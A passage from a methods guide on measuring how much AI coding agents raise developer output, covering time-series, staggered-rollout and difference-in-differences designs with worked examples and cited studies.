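Many analysts fit the model to the logarithm of output. This suits uplift because uplift is a ratio, and exp(b2) is then the uplift in the week the tool arrives. It also requires assuming the exponential baseline.

### Noise, seasons and short baselines

Weekly output is usually autocorrelated, meaning that one week's output is related to the previous week's. A difficult migration can slow a team for a month, for example, so low weeks tend to follow low weeks. In the simplest model, each week's error is a fraction ρ of the previous week's error plus new random variation. With ρ = 0.5, an analyst can estimate average output from thirty weeks about as precisely as from ten independent weeks.

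Autocorrelation mainly affects the stated uncertainty. In the simulations in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, all the methods estimated the jump and slope change correctly on average, but their 95% confidence intervals usually contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, name three common corrections. The Newey-West method keeps the fitted lines and recalculates their standard errors. Prais-Winsten estimates ρ, subtracts ρ times the previous week's value from each week's value, and refits the model. ARMA models describe the pattern of errors explicitly.

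Seasonal patterns can distort the estimated effect. Suppose week 0 of the example falls in early January, so the tool arrives in late July, and holidays cut output by 10% every August. In week 32 the team would merge 14.8 changes instead of 16.4, and the estimated uplift would fall from 1.24 to 1.12. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding a term for each calendar month or a repeating curve, but the 30-week baseline includes no August from which to estimate the holiday effect.

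Their main example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by about 11%. The simple model gave an interval of 0.864 to 0.925 for the ratio of admissions with the ban to admissions without it. Allowing for seasons and for extra variation in the counts widened the interval to 0.839 to 0.953. The ban suited this method unusually well because it had a sharp start date and researchers expected its health effect to appear quickly.

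There is no agreed minimum length for the baseline. Linden's *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (2025) cites rules of thumb that require 3, 8 or 10 points on each side of the intervention. In Linden's own simulations, series of 10 points in total gave unreliable results. With 20 points, random variation of 10% of the starting level and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a jump had to reach 30% to have an 80% chance of detection. With 50 points, it still had to reach 25%. If a team's output varies by 20% instead of 10%, the required jump doubles, so averaging over more developers can make an effect easier to detect than collecting more weeks of data would.

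A longer baseline can also do harm. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including old data if the trend has since changed. For a team adopting a new agent in 2026, a two-year baseline includes weeks with weaker AI tools. The projection then describes continued work with those tools, including any improvement they were bringing, rather than work without AI.

### Structural time series

A Bayesian structural time-series model lets the trend change over time and can include comparison series. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed the version behind Google's CausalImpact software. A simple form is

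Y_t = m_t + s_t + β x_t + noise

m_(t+1) = m_t + d_t + noise

d_(t+1) = d_t + noise

Here m_t is the current level of output, d_t is its current slope and s_t is the seasonal effect. The series x_t records something the tool should not affect, such as the output of a team without it, and β is the weight of this series in the model. If the level and slope have no noise, the trend is a straight line, as in segmented regression.

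The model estimates all these parts from the weeks before the tool arrives, then generates many possible paths for the weeks afterwards. The average of these paths is the projection, and their spread gives the interval. The interval widens with time because small random changes in slope accumulate. When there are several comparison series, the model tends to give most of them zero weight and averages over plausible combinations of the rest.

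Brodersen and colleagues tested the structural model on an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random. A conventional analysis of the experiment estimated that clicks rose by between 19% and 22%. The model, using the other areas as its comparison, estimated 22%, with an interval from 13% to 30%. When they replaced those areas with search volumes for related keywords, the estimate was 21%, with almost the same interval. For the areas without the campaign, the model estimated a change of 2%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

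This is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable. The campaign lasted six weeks, and its areas were chosen at random rather than because their clicks were about to rise. Developers often choose when to adopt a tool, so adoption may coincide with a change in their work that would have happened anyway.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, applied CausalImpact to engineers at Microsoft. The adopters were active engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a terminal, between 5 and 11 January 2026. The researchers fitted the model to data from the previous 461 days. They used ten comparison series, each the average output of a random group of engineers who never used either tool.

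Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model projected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate was 29% for February and 20% for March and April, a difference well within the uncertainty. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is an estimate of the effect of adding a terminal agent, not of using AI compared with using none.

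The comparison series remove changes that affected both groups, such as holidays, but not changes that affected only the adopters. If engineers tried an agent in early January because they were starting a busy project, the analysis would attribute the project's effect to the agent. To check for such differences, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a pretend launch on 6 October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. This makes a long-standing difference in growth less likely, but it provides little evidence about projects that began in January, and the interval is consistent with a bias of several percentage points.

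### Other changes at the same date

The most serious threat is that something else changed when the tool arrived. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* warns that results from a single group are usually ambiguous, partly because reforms often come in batches. An AI lab, for example, may buy coding agents in the same quarter as it hires engineers, reorganises its teams and opens a new computing cluster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does not estimate a separate effect of one company's AI mandate for this reason. Output changed little at the date of the mandate.

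Suppose the example team also dropped a slow approval step in week 30, and this alone raised output by 10%. Without the tool, output in week 40 would then have been 15.4 instead of 14, so the tool's true uplift would be 18/15.4 = 1.17. Because the recorded output is the same in both cases, no statistical test on this series can distinguish an uplift of 1.29 from an uplift of 1.17 plus a 10% gain from dropping the approval step.

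If the lab recorded the other change, the analyst can add it to the regression. For example, if computing power per engineer rose and fell during the baseline, the regression can estimate its effect on output. This fails if computing power stayed constant until week 30 and then doubled, because it then changes only when D_t does. Dividing output by headcount corrects for a larger team, but not for new hires who are more skilled than their colleagues or who take up those colleagues' time with questions.

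A comparison series corrects for unrecorded changes, as long as they affect both groups equally. If a team without the tool also dropped the approval step, its output in week 40 would be 10% above its own projection. Dividing the tool users' ratio of actual to projected output by the comparison team's gives 1.286 / 1.10 = 1.17, the correct estimate of the tool's effect.

The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst uses the comparison series. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, simulated an intervention with a true effect of 2 and a separate shock that hit the treated and comparison groups on the same date. Without a comparison series, the estimate was off by about 50% of the true effect. Analysing the difference between the two series removed almost all of this error. Adding a flexible curve for time kept the error low in long series, even when the groups had drifted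 apart irregularly. For uplift, the equivalent is to analyse the difference in log output between the two series.

Using the comparison series as a predictor in the regression left the error at about 50%, probably because the regression estimates the predictor's weight mostly from how the two series move together within each period. If they shared few movements, the weight is close to zero and the shock stays in the estimate. Structural time-series models also use comparison series as predictors, so they have a similar weakness when the baseline contains no shocks common to both groups.

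A comparison also overestimates the uplift if the new computing cluster goes only to the team with agents. Spillovers make the estimate too low, because the comparison team's output also rises if it starts using software that the first team built with AI. Checking that the two series moved in parallel beforehand is of limited help. With 24 data points and noise that changed over time, the test used by Manca and colleagues detected diverging trends only about a quarter of the time.

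Another check is to look at an outcome that the tool should not affect, such as the number of broken servers that technicians replace. If that number also jumps in week 30, a general change in staffing or effort becomes a more likely explanation. But AI may free time that people then spend on that work, in which case a real effect of AI would look like a confounder. This check also misses changes that affect only coding, such as dropping a code approval step.

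Removing a tool can be as informative as introducing it, because if output rises when developers get the tool and falls when they lose it, any other cause would have to start and stop on the same dates. The export directive that cut off Fable 5 gave Hua a test of this kind. Microsoft soon told most of its engineers that it would discontinue their Claude Code licences and directed them to Copilot CLI. Comparing their output before and after that switch would measure the difference between two agents rather than the effect of having one. Removal also fails as a test when people keep habits or software that they acquired through the tool.

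### Anticipation and early access

Developers may change their behaviour before a tool arrives. Suppose they hear about it four weeks ahead and each week put off two tedious changes that an agent could make. Output in weeks 26 to 29 is two changes a week below its usual level. A straight line fitted to weeks 0 to 29 tilts down slightly and projects 12.6 for week 40 instead of 14. The estimated uplift at week 40 rises from 1.29 to 1.43, even if the developers cleared the backlog weeks earlier.

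*Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (2020) describes the usual remedy of moving the start date back to when planning began. In the example, a line fitted only to weeks 0 to 25 projects 14 again. The analyst should also leave out the weeks when the team works through its backlog. This remedy requires a date on which people learned of the tool, but developers who follow AI news always expect a better model soon. Cho points out that such expectations bias the estimate when they grow as a release approaches, but not when they are steady, because steady expectations are already part of the baseline.

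Early access lowers the estimated uplift if an analyst dates adoption from a tool's public release. GitHub released Copilot CLI generally on 25 February 2026, but Microsoft's engineers could already get it through a preview programme, so the public date would be too late for them.

### Gradual adoption

Even when everyone gets access on the same day, people start using a tool at different times. At the company studied in *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), about 4% of engineers used the new AI coding tool in the first month. The share reached 83% by the sixth month and later settled at around 60%.

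Suppose the tool consistently raises each user's output by 30%. Company-wide output would be 1.01 times what it would have been without the tool in the first month, 1.25 times at the peak and 1.18 times later. A segmented regression that starts at launch would show almost no jump, followed by several months of growth. An analyst who looked only at the later months might conclude that the tool's benefit was wearing off, although its effect on each user had not changed.

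One remedy is to replace D_t with the share of staff who used the tool that week. The coefficient then estimates the effect of moving from no users to all users. This estimate will be too high if people use the tool more in busy weeks, and it will predict the effect of full adoption poorly if the keenest early users gain most. The analyst can instead drop the rollout months and compare only the settled period with the baseline. This avoids modelling the rollout, but at this company even the first comparison would require projecting the old trend at least six months ahead.

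The analyst can also estimate when output changed. *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data* (2017) describes a model for hospitals that estimates the date of a change instead of assuming an immediate effect. This helps when an effect has an unknown delay, but the change it detects may have another cause. Searching over many dates also makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore recommend deciding whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or a delay before looking at the results.

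Adoption has no clear date across the software industry. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted a segmented regression to the number of new packages on four public registries. They allowed one break after ChatGPT's release and another in February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code. Growth accelerated after the second break on all four registries. But the acceleration remained when they moved that break by up to six months in either direction, and the best-fitting date differed between registries.

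Their results for ChatGPT are a further reason for caution. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, yearly growth averaged 26% before ChatGPT, 1% between the two breaks and 23% afterwards. Few people would conclude that ChatGPT caused the slowdown, and if something else could slow growth by that much, it could also have restored it by changing or ending. The rise on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, is harder to dismiss, since growth went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. Malo and colleagues do not claim that agents caused either rise, and mention spam, registry rules and changes in the number of developers as other possible causes.

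### A new model every few weeks

Developers also switch models quickly. In Hua's counts of public pull requests that name a Claude model, the most common was Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, Opus 4.5 in January (narrowly) and Opus 4.6 in February. Mentions of Opus 4.6 rose from 13 in January to 4,639 in February, while mentions of Opus 4.5 fell by two thirds.

An analyst can estimate a separate jump and change in slope for each release, but with a release every six weeks, weekly data provide only six points for estimating each pair. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives a more favorable general assessment of short series than Linden does, but it too concludes that several interventions or a curved trend make the method difficult to use.

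Overlapping effects can hide the gain completely. Suppose a new model arrives every five weeks and eventually raises output by 5%, but developers take ten weeks to learn to use it well and improve at a steady rate. At any time they are still learning to use the two latest models, so output rises smoothly by about 1% a week, with no jump or change in slope at any release. A segmented regression would treat the whole rise as the background trend and estimate an uplift of 1 (no effect) for every model, even though the models together raise output by about 66% a year. A search for a break in the trend of a lab's capability index could fail in the same way.

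Averaging the change around many releases reduces noise but misses gains that arrive too slowly to show up before the next release. Treating all the models as one long intervention includes those gains, but the baseline must then end before the first model. For a lab that has used AI for years, that means projecting the baseline trend much further than the 74 weeks over which the straight line and the exponential diverged.

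## Multiple-baseline designs

In a multiple-baseline design, teams get a tool on different dates, and researchers record every team's output from the start. The tool is a credible cause if each team's output changes when that team gets the tool and not before. If every team got the tool on the same day, anything else that happened around that day could explain a change in output. When the dates differ, another explanation has to fit all of them.

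Suppose one team gets a coding agent in week 6, another gets it in week 12, and each team's output jumps when it gets the agent. If the first team also dropped a slow approval step in week 6, that could explain its jump, but not why the second team's output stayed level until week 12 and then rose. If the agent had no effect, each additional team whose output jumped when it got the agent would require another coincidence.

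### Origins and standards

Multiple-baseline designs come from behavioural research in which psychologists study a few people closely instead of comparing large groups. Baer, Wolf and Risley described the design in 1968 as an alternative to reversal, where the researcher introduces a treatment, withdraws it and checks whether behaviour returns to its old level. Reversal doesn't work for treatments with lasting effects, such as a coding agent that leaves useful software and habits behind. A multiple-baseline design can still be used for these treatments because it doesn't involve withdrawing them.

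The design allows two kinds of comparison. The within-team comparison is between each team before and after its own start, repeated across teams to see whether the same change recurs. The across-team comparison is between a team that has just started and teams still waiting. *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* (Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues, 2022) argues that textbooks rely too heavily on the across-team comparison, which can reveal an outside event only if the event affects several teams in similar ways. For example, a team's output may rise because an obstructive manager left in the week its agent arrived. The waiting teams' output stays level, so the agent appears to be responsible for the improvement.

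*Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets standards for the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research. A multiple-baseline study must start the intervention at three or more different times, with at least five measurements before and five after each start. Three before and three after are enough to pass "with reservations". The evidence is strong if there are at least three cases and all of them show the effect, and moderate if at least three show it but another does not.

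These thresholds are partly conventions. Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement of three demonstrations has no formal basis, and CEC-DR (2021), the research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, objected to the minimum of five measurements. Development teams can easily meet that minimum with five weeks of weekly counts.

A stricter requirement is that the researcher decides when each case starts using the tool. Staggered adoption dates from old logs don't qualify, because teams may have adopted the tool just when they expected it to help. Analyzing those dates requires the statistical models for comparing earlier and later adopters.

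### Drawing the order at random

A lab that chooses when each team gets an agent can bias its estimate by starting with the teams in greatest need, which Kratochwill and colleagues warn against. A team that has just had its worst quarter will probably recover somewhat with or without an agent, so if it goes first, the lab will credit the agent with that recovery. Randomizing the order prevents this and makes the rollout a small experiment with its own statistical test.

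If the tool had no effect on anyone, each team would have produced the same output whatever its place in the order. The analyst can therefore keep the recorded output and recalculate the average change for every order the draw could have produced. The one-sided p-value is the share of these orders, including the real one, that give a change at least as large as the real order does. With k teams there are k! possible orders, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/k!.

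| Teams | Possible orders | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 = 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 = 0.008 |

Three teams satisfy the Clearinghouse's minimum, but they can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Unlike segmented regression, this permutation test doesn't need a model of the trend or of how one week's output depends on the last. Nguyen and Ferron (2014), in *How to Analyze Single-Case Studies in Education*, give three conditions for it to be valid. The researchers must really have randomized, the analyst must recalculate the measure of change over the set of orders the draw could have produced, and whoever chose that measure must not have known the result of the draw.

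Nguyen and Ferron applied the test to five mothers who were learning a technique for encouraging speech in their autistic children. After training began, the mothers' average score for using the technique correctly rose by 1.70 points. This was the third-largest result among the 120 possible orders, so the p-value was 3/120 = 0.025.

Researchers can also randomize the start dates. If they randomly assign each of three teams to its own separate window, then randomly pick one of four start weeks within each window, there are 3! × 4³ = 384 possible schedules and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.003. The gain is smaller than it looks because moving a start by a week barely changes the averages before and after it.

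### A worked example with five teams

Suppose a lab gives a coding agent to five teams in random order, over 36 weeks divided into six-week blocks. The table shows merged changes per engineer in each block, in bold for blocks when the team had the agent.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 20 | **25** | **26** | **24** | **26** | **24** | 20 | 25 | 5 |
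| Data | 16 | 18 | **22** | **21** | **23** | **22** | 17 | 22 | 5 |
| Training | 22 | 21 | 23 | **27** | **28** | **29** | 22 | 28 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | 18 | 18 | 23 | 22 | **24** | **22** | 20.25 | 23 | 2.75 |
| Product | 20 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 20 | **26** | 21 | 26 | 5 |

The average change is (5 + 5 + 6 + 2.75 + 5) / 5 = 4.75. Four teams' figures rose when their turn came, but Infrastructure's rose in block 3, two blocks before its turn.

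If the draw had put Infrastructure in block 3 and Data in block 5, the same recorded output would have Infrastructure's average rising by 4.75, from 18 to 22.75, and Data's by 3.25, from 19.25 to 22.5. The average change over all five teams would then be 4.8, slightly more than the real order gives. None of the other 118 orders gives an average change as large as 4.75, so two of the 120 orders give a change at least as large as the real one, and the p-value is 2/120 = 0.017.

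The average change over all 120 orders is 3.2, well above zero. Every team produced more at the end than at the beginning, so most ways of dividing the 36 weeks show a rise. A small p-value means the rises matched the schedule unusually closely, not just that output grew.

This would count as moderate evidence under the Clearinghouse's standards, because the Infrastructure team's output before its start overlaps with its output afterward. The lab should find out what happened to that team in block 3, since neither the p-value nor the rating explains it.

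### Stepped-wedge trials

Medical researchers use the same schedule in stepped-wedge trials, where groups such as clinics or hospital wards switch to a new treatment in random order until all of them have it. These trials often include more groups than behavioural studies do, and analysts usually fit a model to estimate the size of the effect, which the permutation test alone doesn't provide. A simple version is

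Y_gt = a_g + c_t + b D_gt + e_gt

Y_gt is the output of team g in block t. a_g is the team's usual output, c_t is whatever raises or lowers every team's output in that block, and e_gt is random variation. D_gt is 1 if the team has the tool and 0 otherwise, so b is the tool's effect.

For the five teams, b is 3.8 merged changes. Engineers with the agent averaged 24.6 changes per block, so the model implies 20.8 without it, an uplift of 1.19. Dividing the "after" column's average by the "before" column's gives 1.24, which is too high because more teams have the agent in the later blocks, when output was rising anyway. The c_t terms remove that shared growth. The model assumes that the teams' output would have risen and fallen together without the agent, and that the agent has its full effect from the first block.

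Nguyen and Ferron recommend running both a permutation test and a model. The permutation test relies on few assumptions but doesn't estimate an effect. In their example, a model that let the effect differ between mothers estimated an average gain of 1.64 points from a baseline of 1.65, but its assumptions can hardly be checked with five short series.

### A real rollout with random dates

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes a staggered rollout of GitHub Copilot at an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. In autumn 2023, the company invited 3,054 developers over about six weeks, with a random start date for each team. The paper uses the invitation dates to estimate Copilot's effect on developers who took it up, and reports a 54% rise in pull requests with a standard error of 43 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval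 runs from roughly −30% to +138%, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether Copilot raised or lowered the number of pull requests.

Having thousands of developers did not help much, because the teams differed in access for six weeks at most and many people did not start using the tool right away. Weekly output was also very noisy, with developers completing no pull requests in about two thirds of weeks. Longer gaps between start dates would have provided more weeks in which only some teams had Copilot.

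Slow take-up also dilutes the effect of access. Dividing the rise in a team's output by the share of the team that uses the tool recovers the gain per user, provided that access has no effect on non-users. The permutation test avoids this correction by using only the dates of access, which are assigned at random, whereas enthusiasm affects when people start using the tool.

### Spillovers between teams

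Researchers use the waiting teams to estimate what the other teams would have produced without the tool, so the comparison is misleading if the tool affects the waiting teams too. Slocum and colleagues credit Kazdin and Kopel with noticing in 1975 that the design relies on two assumptions that are hard to reconcile: the treatment affects only the team that has it, but outside events affect every team. If AI's benefits spread to the waiting teams, every team will improve, and researchers may attribute the whole improvement to an outside event.

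If the tool multiplies the output of teams that have it by u and the output of teams still waiting for it by v, comparing the two groups gives an estimate of u/v. With u = 1.3, the estimate is 1.18 if the waiting teams' output rises 10% and 1.44 if it falls 10%.

| Spillover | Waiting teams' output | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| They use software or tests that other teams built with AI | Rises | Too low |
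| They repair faults in other teams' AI-written code | Falls | Too high |
| A colleague joins from a team with the tool and brings its methods | Rises | Too low |
| Their best developers leave for teams with the tool | Falls | Too high |
| They copy AI workflows, or use the tool through personal accounts | Rises | Too low |
| Other teams' extra changes fill the shared reviewers' queue | Falls | Too high |

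When teams share overloaded reviewers, a team with an agent can appear to gain even if the company as a whole doesn't. Suppose five teams each submit 20 changes a week and a shared group of reviewers can approve 100. One team gets an agent and submits 26. If the reviewers approve the same fraction of every team's changes, that team now merges 24.5 a week and each of the others merges 18.9. Comparing the teams gives an uplift of 1.3, although the company still merges 100 changes. If all five teams had the agent, they would submit 130 changes and merge 100, an uplift of 1, meaning no gain. This is a realistic risk, since Chen and Stratton found that code review was the bottleneck at firms with agents.

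Randomizing the order does not solve this problem. A small p-value is evidence that the order of access affected somebody's output, and in this example it did so by shifting reviewers' time from one team to another. The lab should also track total merged changes, the length of the review queue, and how long changes from teams still waiting for the tool stay in it. Giving each team its own reviewers would prevent this shift, but the estimate would still miss any bottleneck that appears only once everyone has the tool.

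Staff transfers are easier to handle. The analyst can count each person's output under the team they belonged to when the lab randomized the rollout order, even after a transfer. This lowers the estimate because the two groups then differ less in access to the tool, but it prevents strong developers who move to teams with the tool from inflating the estimate.

Copied practices are harder to contain, because engineers seem more likely to try AI tools when people they work with use them. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that an engineer's odds of first using Copilot CLI in a given week were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the colleagues they exchanged code reviews with had recently used it, compared with none. The odds were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had used it, and 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had. These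 figures may partly reflect similar people working together rather than influencing one another. Either way, giving the agent to one team while its sister teams wait encourages the waiting teams to copy its practices.

A lab can use its logs to count how often each pair of teams reviews each other's code, changes the same files and exchanges staff, then group closely connected teams into units that get access together. Larger units contain more of the spillovers, but grouping teams leaves fewer units. If the lab merges five teams into three units, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/120 to 1/6.

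Units shouldn't be completely isolated either. Slocum and colleagues point out that units with more in common are more likely to experience the same outside events, which makes the across-team comparison more informative. Good units might be product groups that have separate code and reviewers but share a release calendar, a computing cluster and a holiday schedule. Sharing a cluster brings back some risk, because agents that launch many experiments can slow down the waiting teams.

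The staggered dates also help to detect spillovers. A spillover should change the waiting teams' output after each new team starts, and more strongly in the teams that work with the new team, whereas a reorganisation changes their output on the date it happens. In the five-team example, Product's output stayed between 20 and 22 for five blocks while the other teams got the agent. This makes large spillovers to Product unlikely, unless gains and losses cancelled out.

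### Staged access to a new model inside a lab

An AI lab with a new internal model could give its units access in random order while the waiting units keep the current model. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the refusals that damaged METR's second trial should be less of a problem. This design would estimate the new model's uplift over the current one.

The gap between starts should be long enough for people to take up the model and for its effect to appear before the next unit begins. Take-up can be slow. In a separate trial at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Slocum and colleagues also want the gap to be long enough that no single outside event could plausibly explain two of the changes.

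If five units start six weeks apart, the last starts 24 weeks after the first, and by then the lab will probably have a better model. Company upheavals can also disrupt long schedules. Accenture abandoned one Copilot trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants.

One solution is to use two-week gaps and draw a new order for each model. With five units, three rollouts have 120³ (about 1.7 million) possible combinations of orders. A unit that waits longest for one model may also go first for the next. However, the lab would mainly measure each model's early effect, before people have learned to use it well. If units are still adjusting to one model when the next arrives, the effects overlap.

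A lab need not delay anyone's start to collect a baseline, because the logs already contain one. Behavioural researchers often have to observe people for weeks before treatment begins, while a lab can look back over a year of weekly counts. The lab should exclude periods when a unit used much older models, and include at least five weeks of data before the first unit starts and at least five after the last unit starts.

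The lab also needs to choose its outcomes before drawing the order. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using only five. If a tool does nothing and an analyst tests five independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one will appear to show an effect is 23%. A written plan should name one main outcome and state how to measure change, which weeks to include and how to handle people who move or leave. It can list quality and review time as secondary outcomes.

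Delay is the main drawback. With six-week gaps, the five units wait 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 weeks, a total of 60 unit-weeks. If the new model has an uplift of 1.19, the lab loses 0.19 × 60 = 11.4 weeks of one unit's normal output, compared with giving everyone access at once. With two-week gaps, it loses 3.8 weeks. If limited computing capacity or security checks already force the lab to expand access in stages, a random order adds no delay on average, but managers can no longer decide who goes first.

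Managers may resist even a short wait. Microsoft ended its trial early when developers in the control group sought access to Copilot. Cui and colleagues report that the electronics manufacturer staggered its rollout instead of keeping a separate control group because managers would postpone access only for a limited time.

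## Comparing earlier and later adopters

Most companies don't randomize when developers get AI. Ana might start using an agent in March, Ben in June and Chloe never, each for their own reasons. Difference-in-differences uses these dates to estimate AI's effect. It compares the change in adopters' output with the change in non-adopters' output over the same months, counting people as non-adopters until they start using AI.

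### The two-group formula

With one group of adopters, one comparison group and two periods,

effect = (adopters' output after − adopters' output before) − (comparison group's output after − comparison group's output before)

Suppose adopters go from 20 merged changes a month to 30, while the comparison group goes from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 10 − 2 = 8 merged changes a month. Measuring each group against its own past removes lasting differences such as skill, and subtracting the comparison group's increase removes whatever affected both groups.

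Comparing the two groups' changes in output isolates AI's effect only under the parallel trends assumption, which is that adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's without AI. "The same amount" can mean a number or a percentage. If adopters went from 20 changes to 30 while the comparison group went from 10 to 12, the comparison group gained 2 changes, or 20%. If adopters would also have gained 2 changes, their output without AI is 22 and the uplift is 30/22 = 1.36. If they would also have gained 20%, it is 24 and the uplift is 1.25. The two versions cannot both be true when the groups start at different levels and the comparison group's output changes. Many studies of AI tools analyse the logarithm of output, which means assuming equal percentage changes.

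### Event-study plots

An event study estimates a separate effect for each month before and after adoption:

log(Y_it) = a_i + c_t + (sum over k of d_k E_itk) + e_it

Y_it is developer i's output in month t, a_i is that developer's usual level, c_t is the change in month t that all developers share, and e_it is random variation. E_itk is 1 if month t comes k months after developer i's adoption and 0 otherwise, with negative k for the months before. The analyst leaves out k = −1, so d_k is the difference between output in month k and output in the month before adoption, after removing the shared change.

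The plot shows d_k against k. Under parallel trends, the points before adoption should lie near zero. The points after adoption show whether the effect arrives at once, grows or fades. A d_k of 0.2 is an uplift factor of exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22.

### When earlier adopters serve as the comparison

Researchers often want a single number instead of a plot, and for a long time they got it from a two-way fixed-effects regression. It has the same form as the stepped-wedge model in the previous section:

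Y_it = a_i + c_t + b D_it + e_it

D_it is 1 once developer i has adopted AI. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that b is a weighted average of every two-group comparison in the data. In some of these comparisons, earlier adopters are the control group for people adopting now. Those comparisons can bias b unless AI's effect stays constant after adoption, and the effect usually changes as people learn to use the tool and the models improve.

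Take three teams of equal size whose output would stay at 10 changes a month without AI. Months with AI are in bold.

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | **11** | **13** |
| Late | 10 | 10 | **11** |
| Never | 10 | 10 | 10 |

AI raises output by 1, 3 and 1 in the three bold months, an average of 1.67. Without the Never team, the regression makes two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, Early gains 1 and Late gains nothing, which gives the correct effect of 1. Between months 2 and 3, Late gains 1 from adopting, while Early gains 2 from getting better at using AI. Using Early as the control gives 1 − 2 = −1, although every effect in the table is positive. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so b, the estimated effect of AI, is 0.

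Adding the Never team raises b to 1, which is still too low. With these three teams and months, Early's gain of 3 gets no weight.

If the effect fades, the comparison overestimates it instead. Suppose AI adds 3 to Early's output in month 2 but only 1 in month 3, when it adds 3 to Late's. Using Early as the control for Late then gives an estimate of 3 − (−2) = 5, although AI never added more than 3 to either group's output.

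This problem can be large enough to matter in real data. For a study of US states' minimum-wage increases, *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) calculates that about 20% of the regression's weight fell on comparisons with states that had already raised their minimum wage. The average estimate from those comparisons was −0.006, while the average from comparisons with untreated states was +0.006. *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019) advises researchers to calculate these weights for their own data, and notes that having a large group of people who never adopt reduces the weight on the faulty comparisons.

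### Two estimators that avoid the problem

The econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each cohort, meaning everyone who adopted in the same month, in each month after adoption:

effect = (cohort's output now − its output in the month before adopting) − (the same change among people who still have not adopted)

In the table, this gives 1 for Early in month 2, 3 for Early in month 3 and 1 for Late in month 3. The analyst averages these effects, weighting by cohort size, and gets the correct 1.67. Without the Never team, the method could estimate only Early's effect in month 2, because by month 3 no team without AI is left for comparison. This becomes a serious limit once almost every developer uses AI.

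Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess proposed an imputation method. It fits a_i + c_t using only observations without AI, meaning adopters' months before adoption and every month of people who never adopt. The fitted values predict what each adopter would have produced later without AI, and the estimated effect is actual output minus this prediction. This method also gives 1, 3 and 1.

In real data, the two methods can give different estimates. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates effects separately for each cohort and measures change from a single month, which makes it noisy when cohorts are small. The imputation method pools all the months without AI, so it is usually more precise, but it assumes parallel trends over that whole period.

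### Adopting when a busy project begins

Both estimators still assume parallel trends, and developers often break that assumption by choosing when to adopt. Suppose Ana normally merges 20 changes a month. In March she begins a project that needs many small changes, and without AI she would merge 26. She sets up an agent because of the workload, and it raises her output by 10%, to 28.6. Her colleagues' output stays flat. Every method so far gives an uplift of 28.6/20 = 1.43, but AI's true uplift is 1.10. The remaining factor of 1.30 is selection bias again. Comparing Ana with herself removes the effect of her skill, but not the effect of her busier month.

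The bias can also create a false pattern over time. If the project ends in May and Ana returns to 22 changes a month, the estimated effect falls from 43% to 10%. A reader of the event-study plot would probably conclude that the agent's benefit had shrunk, although the true effect was 10% throughout.

People also adopt after a bad month. If Ana was ill in February and merged only 15 changes, returning to 20 in March looks like an uplift of 1.33 when measured from February, even if the tool has no effect. Using the average of the six months before adoption as the baseline, as the imputation method would, reduces the apparent uplift to about 1.04. If developers instead adopt AI because they have hit a hard problem, the estimate is too low, since their output would have fallen anyway.

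If developers adopt an AI tool when they start a busy project, matching them to colleagues with similar past output doesn't remove the project's effect, because that output predates the project. A better comparison group is developers who started a similar project in the same month without changing tools. The analyst needs project start dates and task assignments to identify them. Asking developers why they adopted when they did also helps.

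Even an unbiased estimate would describe people who adopted when AI suited their work. Developers who have put off adopting may gain less.

### What flat pre-trends can show

Researchers usually support the parallel trends assumption with data from the months before adoption. If adopters and the comparison group moved together for a year, a long-standing difference in growth is unlikely to explain a sudden gap after adoption. A longer record strengthens this argument because it gives a difference in trends more time to emerge, as the World Bank blog Development Impact points out.

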